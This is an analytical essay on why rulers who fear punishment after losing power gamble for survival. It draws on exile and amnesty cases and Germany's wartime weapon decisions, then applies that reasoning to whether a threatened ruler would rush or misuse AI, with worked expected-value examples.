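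The promise lasted less than three years. Human rights groups and Western governments, including some that had helped arrange the exile, pressed Nigeria to give Taylor up. George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until Nigeria did so. In March 2006 Liberia's new president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand him over. Nigeria agreed, and its police caught him near the border with Cameroon. The Sierra Leone court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

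Krcmaric argues that hosts easily break promises to protect a fallen ruler because he is of little use to them, so even mild pressure can outweigh the benefit of sheltering him. The governments that want a ruler to leave can't bind themselves to their promises either, because they no longer need to keep him satisfied once he has gone and the fighting has stopped.

Taylor accepted exile five years after Pinochet's arrest, with criminal charges already against him, which is evidence against the idea that the arrest ended exile as an option. But he was close to defeat, and the table above suggests that a leader in that position will accept exile even when it is dangerous. The peace may therefore have depended more on his desperation than on his trust in Obasanjo. Nigeria's treatment of him gives future rulers with better chances of winning a reason to refuse exile.

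A powerful host can more credibly promise protection. Krcmaric's book cites Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a ruler who fought on because exile was no longer safe. But when rebels closed in on Damascus in December 2024, Assad fled to Russia, which doesn't belong to the ICC and has little reason to give in to Western pressure. The threat of prosecution may have narrowed the choice of host country more than it ruled out exile.

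Exile can also lead to unrest later. *I'll Be Back?*, which Krcmaric wrote with Abel Escribà-Folch, links exiled leaders to civil conflicts, coups and protests in their home countries. One of its two tests compares leaders who escaped into exile with leaders who were killed, since both groups had lost power. This is fairer than a comparison with leaders who retired quietly. But a government deciding whether to offer exile needs to know whether the later unrest is worse than the fighting the offer would prevent, and neither test measures that.

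Kubota and colleagues tracked 91 leaders exiled between 1970 and 2014 and found that 58% returned home. Most of those who returned held public office again. About half of the leaders had political influence at home while abroad. A good chance of returning makes exile more attractive to a ruler, but it also makes a successor who fears a comeback less willing to accept it.

### Amnesty

An amnesty is a promise by the leader's own country not to prosecute. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue that such promises often fail to persuade dictators to leave, because an opposition that offers amnesty to gain power has much less reason to honor it once in office. A later government or court can also undo an amnesty that the first successor granted sincerely. In 1990 Argentina's president pardoned Jorge Videla, who had led the military junta that seized power in 1976. The courts later struck down the pardon,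 and Videla died in prison in 2013.

An amnesty at home doesn't bind the ICC. When Uganda's president offered the leaders of the Lord's Resistance Army an amnesty in 2006, a spokesperson for the court replied that Uganda was obliged to help arrest them. Leaders who can't rely on amnesty may look for another exit instead of fighting on. Kim (2024) argues that limits on amnesty make exile more appealing to rebel leaders, especially in countries where arrest is less likely. Prosecution may therefore discourage presidents from going into exile but encourage rebels to do so.

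Colombia tried to keep some punishment without making it severe enough to prevent peace. Its 2016 agreement with the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, granted an amnesty for rebellion but not for the worst war crimes. Commanders who confess to those crimes can serve sentences of five to eight years outside prison, which many victims consider far too light. Prorok notes that the ICC complicated the talks by ruling out a full amnesty, but the two sides still reached a deal. Such an arrangement gives future leaders less reason to think that a massacre will go unpunished.

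### Constitutional immunity

A constitution is usually harder to change than an ordinary law, so immunity written into one should be more reliable than a politician's word. Chile's 1980 constitution, which Pinochet's government wrote, let him become a senator for life with immunity from prosecution. He also stayed in command of the army for eight years after leaving the presidency in 1990. This protection probably made it easier for him to accept his defeat in a referendum on extending his rule.

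Pinochet's protection from prosecution in Chile didn't bind Britain, and his arrest there weakened it at home too. Chile's Supreme Court stripped him of immunity in 2000, a few months after he returned, though he died in 2006 without a conviction. The New Statesman reported that his arrest had encouraged victims across Latin America to challenge the deals protecting former rulers.

Immunity can also fail when a friendly successor changes sides. Frederick Chiluba left the presidency of Zambia in 2002 and was succeeded by Levy Mwanawasa, whom he had chosen himself. Within months, Mwanawasa asked parliament to lift Chiluba's immunity so that prosecutors could charge him with corruption, and parliament agreed. (A court acquitted him in 2009.)

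Rodrigo Duterte of the Philippines relied on political allies more than on formal immunity. His "war on drugs" killed more than 6,000 people according to the police, and up to 30,000 according to human rights groups. He withdrew his country from the ICC in 2019 and left office at the end of his term in 2022. His daughter had just become vice-president as an ally of his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and Marcos at first refused to cooperate with the court. The alliance then collapsed, and in March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte and put him on a plane to The Hague.

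Duterte's trial opened on 30 November 2026. He pleaded not guilty to three charges of crimes against humanity, covering his time as mayor of Davao City and as president. ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that the charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders, and that prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses. Duterte is 81 and could receive a life sentence. Withdrawing the Philippines from the ICC didn't protect him, because the court can still try crimes committed while the country was a member.

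This case could deter a president approaching a term limit from ordering killings. But a president who has already ordered them might conclude that it is safer to stay in power, or to hand over only to someone he can control.

That president would also have to judge how long the court's power will last. The United States has imposed sanctions on the ICC and its staff. *'The Punisher' Duterte on trial* (Cole 2026) reports that less than two weeks before the trial, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin said after a summit that the court should not abuse its jurisdiction. If this pressure makes prosecution less likely, Krcmaric's theory predicts that more leaders responsible for atrocities will once again go into exile. The Pinochet arrest made prosecution more likely, so this would test the theory in the opposite direction.

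### The Mo Ibrahim Prize

Exile, amnesty and immunity are meant to make losing power less dangerous. Another approach is to reward leaders for giving it up. The Mo Ibrahim Prize, founded in 2006 by a Sudanese-British telecoms entrepreneur, offers $5 million over ten years to former African heads of state or government who won office democratically, governed exceptionally well and left within their constitutional term.

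A private foundation makes this promise, and it has good reason to keep it because breaking it would destroy the prize's reputation. The prize also gives future leaders a better incentive than amnesty does, since nobody qualifies by committing crimes and then demanding safety. Baturo argues in *Democracy, Development, and Career Trajectories of Former Political Leaders* that leaders are more willing to leave office when they can expect a career afterwards, so money and prestige would plausibly help too.

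But the prize can't protect anyone from arrest, and a ruler who fears prison for past crimes is unlikely to win it. Even an honest president can't count on winning, because the prize committee has often found no suitable winner. A corrupt one may stand to make much more than $5 million from another term. There have also been too few winners to show whether the prize has persuaded anyone to leave, and several would probably have left anyway. One of these was Sirleaf, who had asked Nigeria to hand over Taylor. She left office in 2018 after the two terms that Liberia's constitution allowed.

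## Have losing rulers staked their survival on new weapons before?

A ruler who can't leave office safely and can't win with the forces he has may put his hopes in a new weapon. German leaders faced such decisions in both world wars. In January 1917 they chose to let submarines sink merchant ships without warning, knowing that this could bring the United States into the war. In 1942 and 1943 they put flying bombs and rockets into mass production, but decided against an industrial-scale effort to build an atomic bomb.

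### Holtzendorff's calculation

Under the rules of war at sea, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship, and see to the crew's safety, before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to ram or shell. Germany had started sinking ships without warning in 1915 and again in 1916, and each time had given way to American protests. By late 1916 its submarines were mostly following the rules and still sinking about 400,000 gross tons of shipping a month. (Gross tonnage measures a ship's internal volume.)

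On 22 December 1916 Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff (1916), chief of the naval staff, sent Hindenburg a memorandum promising that an unrestricted submarine campaign would force Britain to sue for peace within five months. According to Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War*, Holtzendorff had spent sixteen months on it, with help from bankers, grain merchants and professors of economics.

Holtzendorff estimated that 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, including 3 million tons of neutral shipping. He expected submarines to sink 600,000 tons a month and to frighten two-fifths of the neutral ships into staying away. His figures for five months work out as follows.

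| | Unrestricted campaign | Campaign under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipping sunk | 3.0 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Neutral shipping frightened away | 1.2 million tons | None |
| Total loss | 4.2 million tons | 2.0 million tons |
| Share of Britain's supply shipping | 39% | About 18% |

Breaking the rules would therefore cost Britain an extra 2.2 million tons, and more than half of that was supposed to come from fear.

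This arithmetic does not show that a 39% loss would make Britain give up. Holtzendorff filled the gap by claiming that the British lacked the discipline for rationing and by pointing to the poor North American harvest of 1916. Karl Helfferich, the deputy chancellor, objected that nobody could say what percentage would break Britain. He also calculated that if the United States joined the war and ate a tenth less grain, the savings could feed Britain for three months. *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (Gay, 2026) reprints his memoirs, those of four other people close to the decision, and a parliamentary report of 1920.

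The navy's past predictions should also have worried its listeners. Bethmann, the chancellor, recalled that in 1915 it had promised a British surrender within six weeks, and in 1916 within six months at most.

Holtzendorff admitted that his plan would probably mean war with the United States. He thought this hardly mattered, because the Americans would lack the ships to bring over many soldiers before Britain gave in. Ludendorff expected five or six American divisions in the first year.

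### The decision at Pless

Holtzendorff insisted on starting by 1 February, so that the campaign could take effect before the summer harvest. He called this the last foreseeable opportunity. On 8 January the military leaders met at Pless, the army's headquarters in Silesia, and agreed to go ahead and to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann refused.

Bethmann arrived the next morning and found the Kaiser already on the generals' side. At a meeting of about half an hour that evening, Bethmann said he could not advise the Kaiser to overrule them. The generals still asked for Bethmann's dismissal the following day.

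If these men all shared Holtzendorff's certainty, the campaign was a mistake rather than a gamble. But Ludendorff later wrote that he hadn't taken the five months literally and had counted on success within twelve, which he thought would still be soon enough. Bethmann wrote that he had told the meeting that neither success nor failure could be proved. But according to Herwig, the minutes record him rating the submarines' chances as very favourable, though he also called them Germany's "last card".

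The generals were afraid of losing the war. Ludendorff wrote that defeat seemed inevitable if the war went on, and the army told the Foreign Office in December that Germany would lose without the submarines. There is much less evidence that the leaders feared personal punishment. In the documents that Gay collects, they discuss army morale, food and Germany's allies, and the only personal penalty mentioned is Bethmann's possible dismissal. Retired generals defending their reputations had little reason to mention any other fear, so their silence is only weak evidence that they had none. Still, the case for calling this a gamble for resurrection rests mainly on the poor odds and the fear of defeat.

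The leaders could have carried on under the rules, or at least waited to see whether President Wilson's attempt to start peace talks succeeded. Wilson renewed his offer on 26 January, after some submarines had already sailed. Six of the seven members of the 1920 committee concluded that the decision at Pless had in practice destroyed his attempt. But the Allies had just harshly rejected Germany's own peace offer, so a tolerable settlement was far from certain.

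### The target met, the promise broken

The submarines sank more than Holtzendorff had said they would. The figures below are German counts from Abbatiello (2016), *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*. British counts are slightly lower for every month shown except April.

| Month of 1917 | Tons sunk | Total since 1 February | Holtzendorff's target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | 520,000 | 0.52 million | 0.6 million |
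| March | 564,000 | 1.08 million | 1.2 million |
| April | 860,000 | 1.95 million | 1.8 million |
| May | 616,000 | 2.56 million | 2.4 million |
| June | 697,000 | 3.26 million | 3.0 million |

Britain kept fighting. Convoys, in which warships escorted merchant ships in groups, can't explain why it had not surrendered by August, although people often credit them. Britain began to adopt convoys only in late April, and they became widespread in July, after the submarines had passed the five-month target. Convoys do explain why sinkings fell later in the war. They were very effective, partly because a few large groups are harder to find than many single ships, and Herwig counts only 393 losses among 95,000 convoyed ships.

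Holtzendorff had misjudged how Britain would adapt. The British government mixed other grains into the bread, ploughed up grassland and gave food priority over other cargoes. Herwig reckons that four ships a day could carry all the grain Britain needed.

The United States declared war on 6 April. Its army was slow to arrive, as the Germans had expected, but by the summer of 1918 about 10,000 Americans were landing in France every day. Almost half of those who crossed under US Navy escort sailed in German liners seized in American ports. Holtzendorff had arranged for the crews of such ships to wreck them. 1914-1918-Online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare* concludes that the submarines sealed Germany's defeat by bringing the United States into the war.

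The deadline also did damage. Helfferich had asked for a delay of only a few weeks, arguing that Britain's grain stocks would keep falling in the meantime. Six weeks after the campaign began, the Tsar abdicated. Ludendorff later wrote that the prospect of a Russian collapse would have changed the whole situation. Bethmann replied, fairly, that Ludendorff had known as much as he had about the chances of a revolution.

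Germany put surprisingly little into the weapon on which it was staking the war. A naval study in 1914 had called for at least 222 submarines. In February 1917 Germany had 111, and only about 32 could be on patrol around Britain at any time. The navy had ordered none between September 1915 and May 1916. The submarine campaign therefore used little steel and labour, and the main harm it did Germany was to bring the United States into the war.

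### Flying bombs and rockets

The V-weapons used a great deal of Germany's steel and labour but brought no new enemy into the war. The V-1 was a small pilotless aircraft that carried about 850 kilograms of explosive, and the V-2 was a ballistic missile with a warhead of about a tonne. Michael Neufeld, a historian of the rocket programme, estimates that the V-2 cost about half a billion wartime dollars. That was a quarter of what the United States spent on the atomic bomb, but it was roughly as heavy a burden for Germany's smaller economy.

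Germany gained very little militarily from these weapons. It launched about 22,400 V-1s and 3,200 V-2s, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The V-2s carried about 3,200 tonnes of explosive over more than six months, while the Royal Air Force dropped about 4,850 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single raid on 12 March 1945. The V-2s killed some 5,000 people, mostly civilians in London and Antwerp, but Antwerp's port stayed open. *The move to Poland*, on the same site, gives an estimate of 20,000 deaths at Mittelbau-Dora, the concentration camp whose prisoners built the rockets. Not all of those who died had worked on the V-2, but its production probably killed more people than its attacks did.

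The V-1 was cheaper than the V-2 but did more to distract the Allies. They put a lot of effort into shooting down V-1s, but spent much less on trying to stop the V-2 because they had no defence against it in flight.

Hitler's position fits the theory better than the generals' did in 1917. The Allies had demanded unconditional surrender in January 1943, so he could not negotiate a moderate defeat, and he could expect no mercy after a disastrous one. For him, any weapon with even a small chance of turning the war was worth trying. The timing also seems to fit. He approved mass production of the V-2 in December 1942, when a German army was surrounded at Stalingrad, and gave it top priority the following July.

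But the rocket did not fly successfully until October 1942, so Hitler could hardly have put it into production much earlier. The German army had begun rocket research in the early 1930s, before he took power, as an ordinary military innovation meant to outrange enemy artillery. Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge, later claimed that a lack of priority had seriously delayed the rocket. *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority* rejects this claim, which suggests that Hitler couldn't have had the rocket much sooner even if he had wanted it more.

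Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that after watching a film of a launch in July 1943, Hitler said the rocket could decide the war, would encourage people at home and would take relatively few resources. If Speer remembered correctly, Hitler believed in the rocket but was badly mistaken about its likely effect and the resources it would need, and he valued it for morale as well as for its military use.

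Propaganda made the two motives hard to separate. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had promised revenge for the bombing of German cities, and the V in V-weapons stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. By November 1944 Speer was asking him to stop raising hopes that the weapons couldn't fulfil. In a statement quoted in the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *German V-Weapons*, Churchill said the Germans hoped to break civilian morale and so escape defeat on the battlefield.

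A weapon can help a doomed ruler by keeping people fighting, even if it has no effect on the enemy. Hitler benefited from each extra month in power, but for most Germans it meant more bombing and more deaths at the front.

It is less clear what Germany gave up. After the war, American investigators estimated that the effort Germany spent on V-weapons in the last year and a half of fighting could have produced 24,000 fighter aircraft. But Germany was so short of fuel and trained pilots by then that many of those fighters would probably have stayed on the ground.

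### The bomb that would have come too late

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and within a year the army was paying for research into its uses. In December 1941, as the German advance on Moscow failed, the army reviewed the project. The army's head of research told the institutes involved that he could justify further support only if their work was certain to produce something useful soon. Early in 1942 the army concluded that it wouldn't, and handed control of most of the work to civilian research bodies.

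Speer looked at the question again that June, when Werner Heisenberg and other physicists briefed him in Berlin. He wrote in his memoirs that he offered them more money because they had asked for so little. When he pressed them for a date, they told him to expect nothing for three or four years. Germany dropped the idea of a bomb and continued a small programme to build a reactor.

The estimate was reasonable. The United States set up the Manhattan Project, its own bomb programme, in August 1942. It had far more money and no enemy bombers overhead, yet it did not test its first bomb until July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. A German bomb finished then would have come too late to help Hitler.

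Historians have offered other reasons for the decision. Heisenberg later hinted that he and his colleagues had been glad not to build a bomb, though many historians doubt that they held back on purpose. German industry was already overstretched, and in early 1942 many German leaders still expected to win fairly soon without a bomb. A desperate government can also turn down a weapon that is slow to build, because it expects to lose before the weapon is ready.

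### Why delivery time matters

A weapon can rescue a ruler only if he is still in power when it arrives. Suppose he can pursue only one of two projects: a quick one that takes five months and has a 20% chance of working, or a slow one that takes three years and has a 90% chance. The table shows how likely each is to rescue him, assuming his monthly risk of losing power stays constant until the weapon is ready.

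| Monthly risk of losing power | Quick weapon rescues him | Slow weapon rescues him |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 20% | 75% |
| 2% | 18% | 43% |
| 5% | 15% | 14% |
| 10% | 12% | 2% |

A fairly secure ruler should choose the slow weapon. Once his monthly risk of losing power rises above about 4.7%, the quick one is the better choice for him, although it is less than a quarter as likely to work. The slow one might still be better for his country, which will need defending whoever governs it.

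Germany's choices fit this pattern. Its leaders accepted the weapons they expected within a year or two and turned down the one that would take longer. But they were relying on promised dates, and the V-1 attacks started in June 1944, about six months later than planned. Anyone who wants money from a desperate ruler also has a reason to promise early delivery, and the navy had been doing so since 1915.

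The example leaves out that a ruler can fund both. Early research is cheap, so even a ruler in danger may keep a slow project going in case he survives. Churchill backed work on an atomic bomb in August 1941, when Britain was in serious danger and his scientists did not expect a bomb before the end of 1943.

### Gambling and ordinary innovation

Secure governments also fund weapons that may not work. Franklin Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project when nobody knew whether a bomb would work. It eventually cost about $2 billion, less than 1% of what the United States spent on the war. If it had failed, the country would have wasted the money but probably still won. Roosevelt had good reason to fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and no reason to expect prison or exile if the project failed. Though very uncertain, it was a sensible bet for the country as well as for him.

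A weapon can be new and likely to fail without being a gamble for resurrection. The submarine campaign looks like a bad bet for Germany, which risked war with the United States to deprive Britain of an extra 2.2 million tons of shipping. But there is little evidence that the leaders who chose it were trying to save themselves. Hitler's survival did depend on avoiding defeat, but he seems to have thought that the V-2 was cheap and might win the war, so he may not have seen it as a bad bet.

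Three decisions can't show how often threatened rulers behave like this, and the two made by Hitler's regime are hardly independent of each other. In both wars, Germany had excellent scientists and engineers, powerful armed forces and enemies with far greater resources, so a German government with nothing personal to fear might also have looked for a technical shortcut. The two bets on new weapons are famous partly because they failed so badly, and historians might now describe Holtzendorff's plan as far-sighted if Britain had given in by August 1917.

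A fairer test would start from all the new weapons that inventors and officers proposed to governments at war, including those the governments rejected. For each proposal, researchers would need the promised delivery date, the cost, and an estimate, made before the decision, of how much danger the leader was in. If the argument about delivery time is right, leaders in the most danger should have rejected slow projects more often than secure leaders did, even when both could afford them.

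## Would a threatened ruler stake the country on an AI breakthrough?

No study appears to have tested whether rulers who fear punishment after losing office take bigger risks with AI. The idea that they might is an analogy with the research on war. Germany's leaders turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, and a ruler facing defeat or revolt might similarly stake the country on an AI breakthrough, meaning an advance in AI large enough to change a state's military or economic position within a few years.

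The closest thing to a test is an experiment with volunteers, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which analysed the choices of 338 people in a two-player race. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The more often a player chose Unsafe, the higher their risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

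Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an unplanned analysis, players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead. This evidence is thin, because chance alone would produce an effect that large about one time in 20 in one version of the analysis and one time in nine in another. The opponent's choice in the previous round was a better predictor of a player's choice than whether the player was behind or ahead.

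The game did include a form of truncated punishment, because a player could suffer the setback only after winning or tying the race. A player who expected to lose therefore had nothing to lose by taking risks. But nobody in the experiment was deciding for a country or faced prison for losing, so the experiment is weak evidence about rulers.

### When would the bet make sense for a ruler?

The AI programme would have to be a high-variance choice, with some chance of changing the ruler's position completely. A small improvement, such as using AI to make the tax office slightly more efficient, would not save a ruler facing revolution. Success would also have to come before the ruler lost power, and failure would have to leave the ruler no worse off than the decline expected otherwise.

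Success would also have to protect the ruler personally, and a stronger country doesn't always mean a safer ruler. A missile shield, for example, wouldn't stop a coup. A system that let a few loyal officials watch everyone else might protect the ruler much better. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI-driven surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

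A threatened ruler could gamble on AI in at least three ways, which require different resources and take different amounts of time.

| Bet | What the ruler needs | When it could help | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rush development and cut safety work | Leading researchers and a great deal of computing power | Probably years | The developers lose control of the system |
| Use an unreliable system in war or repression | An existing model, and soldiers or police to use it | Weeks or months | The system picks the wrong targets or escalates a war |
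| Attack a rival's AI programme | Hackers, saboteurs or missiles | Days or months | The rival retaliates, or its programme survives |

Most of the debate about AI races concerns the first bet, but the second is open to many more rulers because they don't need a breakthrough of their own. The most dangerous version would be letting AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have promised to keep humans in charge of that decision, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would do so. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and suggest that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

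The third bet can only stop a ruler's position from getting worse. It might appeal to a ruler who expects a rival's AI to win a war or bring down the regime, but it would do little to help one whose own officers are plotting.

### A worked example

Suppose again that keeping office is worth 1 to the ruler, losing it safely 0, and losing it with punishment −3. Suppose also that the country is in decline, and that a ruler who accepts this has a 30% chance of keeping office and a 70% chance of being overthrown and punished. Accepting decline is then worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−3) = −1.8 to the ruler.

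The alternative is a crash AI programme with a 40% chance of success, which would keep the ruler in office. It has a 50% chance of ordinary failure, which wastes the money and achieves nothing, and a 10% chance of catastrophe, such as a system that nobody can control. The ruler is punished after either kind of failure, so the programme is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−3) = −1.4. That is better than −1.8, so the ruler gambles.

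Because the ruler's punishment cannot get worse beyond a certain point (it is "truncated"), the danger to the country does not affect this decision. The ruler should prefer any programme with more than a 30% chance of success to decline.

Now suppose a safe exit makes an ordinary loss of office worth 0, but a ruler who causes a catastrophe is still punished. Decline is worth 0.3 and the programme is worth 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, so the ruler turns the programme down. The exit has to depend on avoiding catastrophe, because if it protected the ruler even after one, the programme would be worth 0.4 and the ruler would choose it over decline.

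Few exits are completely safe. Charles Taylor went into exile in Nigeria in 2003 but was arrested there in 2006. In the table, the risk of punishment after an ordinary loss of office varies, but a catastrophe always leads to punishment. The 7% and 80% figures are the shares of leaders punished after regular and forcible removals, respectively, in the Archigos data.

| Risk of punishment after ordinary loss | Value of decline | Value of programme | Ruler's choice |
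| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | Decline |
| 7% | 0.15 | −0.01 | Decline |
| 33% | −0.40 | −0.40 | Either |
| 80% | −1.38 | −1.10 | Gamble |
| Certain | −1.80 | −1.40 | Gamble |

With these numbers, an exit doesn't have to be perfect. It only has to bring the risk of punishment below one in three.

A safe exit is less likely to deter a ruler who thinks catastrophe is unlikely. A ruler who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% instead of 10%, with the same chance of success, values the programme at 0.34 and will gamble even if the exit is completely safe. The exit changes the decision only if the ruler puts the chance of catastrophe above about 3.3%. Experts disagree so widely about the dangers of advanced AI that a ruler could easily find an adviser who would give a lower figure.

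### Could a breakthrough arrive in time?

AI is improving fast enough to tempt a ruler who is short of time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to do it. In November 2026, METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If the trend continued for two years, the length would grow about a hundredfold.

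But a model that can do weeks of programming doesn't immediately win a war. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, and then an army that has learned to use it. In another chapter, Karl Mueller assumes that a country would need more than a few years to integrate artificial general intelligence (AGI) into its economy and armed forces. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of important tasks. Mueller expected it no earlier than the 2030s. That forecast looks less safe after the past year's progress, but the delay between invention and use would remain.

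A slow programme may succeed too late to save the ruler, as a German atomic bomb would have done. If the ruler has a 2% chance of losing power each month, a two-year programme would need about a 65% chance of working to match the 40% chance of success in the example. Even if a five-year programme were certain to work, it would save the ruler only 30% of the time, which is no better than accepting decline.

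Fast progress also gives the ruler a reason to wait. If next year's ordinary commercial model will be better than anything a crash programme could produce, it makes more sense to buy or copy that model. But the ruler's enemies can get it too, so it may not give the ruler much advantage.

### What AI strategists say about rulers

Most research on AI and international security treats each state as a single actor that wants safety or power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states already face what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its project. The methods range from spying, to corrupting a model during training, to missile strikes on data centres.

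Hendrycks and colleagues also describe something close to a gamble for resurrection by a whole country. Officials who think that falling behind would be unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their AI. They compare this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". For contrast, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought that the first atomic test should go ahead only if the risk of igniting the atmosphere was below three in a million.

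The officials in this argument fear for their country, and the authors don't base their case on what happens to officials who lose power. Yet rulers who fear for themselves could weaken the proposed strategy. The authors write that deterrence requires keeping dangerous AI in the hands of rational actors. The ruler in the worked example is rational, but a threat to punish the country does little to deter someone who already expects prison or death.

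Sabotage could still deter this ruler by making the programme less likely to succeed. In the example, the programme is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 30%. If rivals had a one in four chance of wrecking a programme that would otherwise succeed, its chance of success would drop from 40% to 30%, and the ruler would gain nothing by trying it. A threatened ruler is therefore easier to stop with a credible threat of sabotage than with a threat of retaliation afterwards.

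Mueller sorts the ways of preventing attacks on AI projects into three groups: making an attack likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance or rewards. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of attack. Reassurance for a threatened ruler would have to cover the ruler's own future as well as the country's, because a promise from Washington not to dominate the country would calm a ruler who feared Washington but not one who feared a revolution.

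### Adding a leader to the models

Formal models of AI races also usually leave out leaders. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon 2025), two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and that country receives the larger benefit. When this benefit outweighs the perceived risk of going faster, both are likely to speed up. Both could be better off if they slowed down together, but neither wants to do so alone.

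Fear of punishment could lead a leader to speed up AI development even when that is bad for the country. Suppose coming first is worth 4 more to the country than coming second, and going faster raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. The expected gain is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If the expected harm from the extra danger is 1.2, the country should not speed up. But suppose the leader will keep office if the country comes first, and will lose office and be punished if it comes second. If that difference is worth another 4 to the leader, and the leader gives the country's result and their own equal weight, the gain from going faster is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the leader speeds up. If the leader could retire safely, the personal difference would be only 1, and the gain would be 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, which is less than the harm.

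*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also models the United States and China as two actors. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the simplest version of the model each side does best by sabotaging the other. Adding powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike makes the competition worse, but adding dangers shared by both sides can create conditions for cooperation.

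Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, is more hopeful and argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). That argument is about countries' interests, and a moratorium that suits a country might not suit a ruler whose only chance of survival is a breakthrough, just as a moderate peace might not suit a leader who will be punished for signing it.

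### Attacks on a rival's programme

Strategists disagree about whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI. According to Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*, Hendrycks and colleagues think such conflict is quite likely, while a group at the research institute RAND is at the other end of the range. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, finds that the overall probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

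This counts somewhat against the idea that a desperate ruler would attack when their state is behind, since only the leading state would have a monopoly to protect. But the study compares situations that states might face, and a leader's personal danger could make an unlikely attack more attractive. Import AI (2025), a newsletter on AI research, quotes the study's warning that leaders who expected to end up at the mercy of enemies might "roll the iron dice". According to the study, they would also have to believe they could avoid a general war that might destroy them anyway, but a ruler who expects to be overthrown next month has less reason to insist on that condition.

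Patell and Guest come closer than most to considering individual leaders. They discuss how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is difficult partly because US intentions can change when new people take office or current officials change their minds. They also mention that frightened governments might develop AI recklessly to keep up, but they don't ask whether those governments' leaders could retire safely.

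Fearon discusses a ruler's hold on power only in a footnote. He thinks AGI is unlikely to overcome nuclear deterrence, because even a much stronger state could not be confident of destroying all of an enemy's weapons. The outcome of a crisis between nuclear powers would depend partly on which side cared more about what was at stake. He suggests that Kim Jong Un probably cares more about keeping power in North Korea than other countries care about removing him, and might launch missiles if he thought he was losing it. Kim's nuclear weapons already protect him from invasion, so he has less need to bet on AI.

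### Who could place the bet?

Very few governments could attempt a breakthrough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a minority of the world's clusters, but the American lead was large. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. American companies still make the strongest public models. The best models that anyone can download are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American ones.

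Most forcible removals of leaders happen in countries that don't develop leading AI models. Since 2020, soldiers have seized power in Mali, Myanmar, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger, Gabon, Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. No American president has lost office in a coup, and nobody has overthrown China's top leader by force since the Communist Party took power in 1949.

A few cases fall in between. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are building very large data centres, and their hereditary rulers don't leave office by losing elections. But they rely on American chips, so Washington would probably learn of a crash programme and could cut off supplies. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a history of coups, most recently in 1999, when the army jailed the prime minister and later let him go into exile. It couldn't train a leading model, but it could in principle connect an existing one to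 its weapons.

Open models and theft make capable AI easier to get. A ruler with no AI industry can download a capable model and use it to read intercepted messages or choose targets. This may not help much against a foreign army with access to the same model, but it could help more against domestic opponents, who lack the government's phone records and cameras. Spies could also steal a better model. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single undisclosed flaw in common office software or a phone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. The ruler would still need chips to run a stolen model on a large scale, and many more to improve it.

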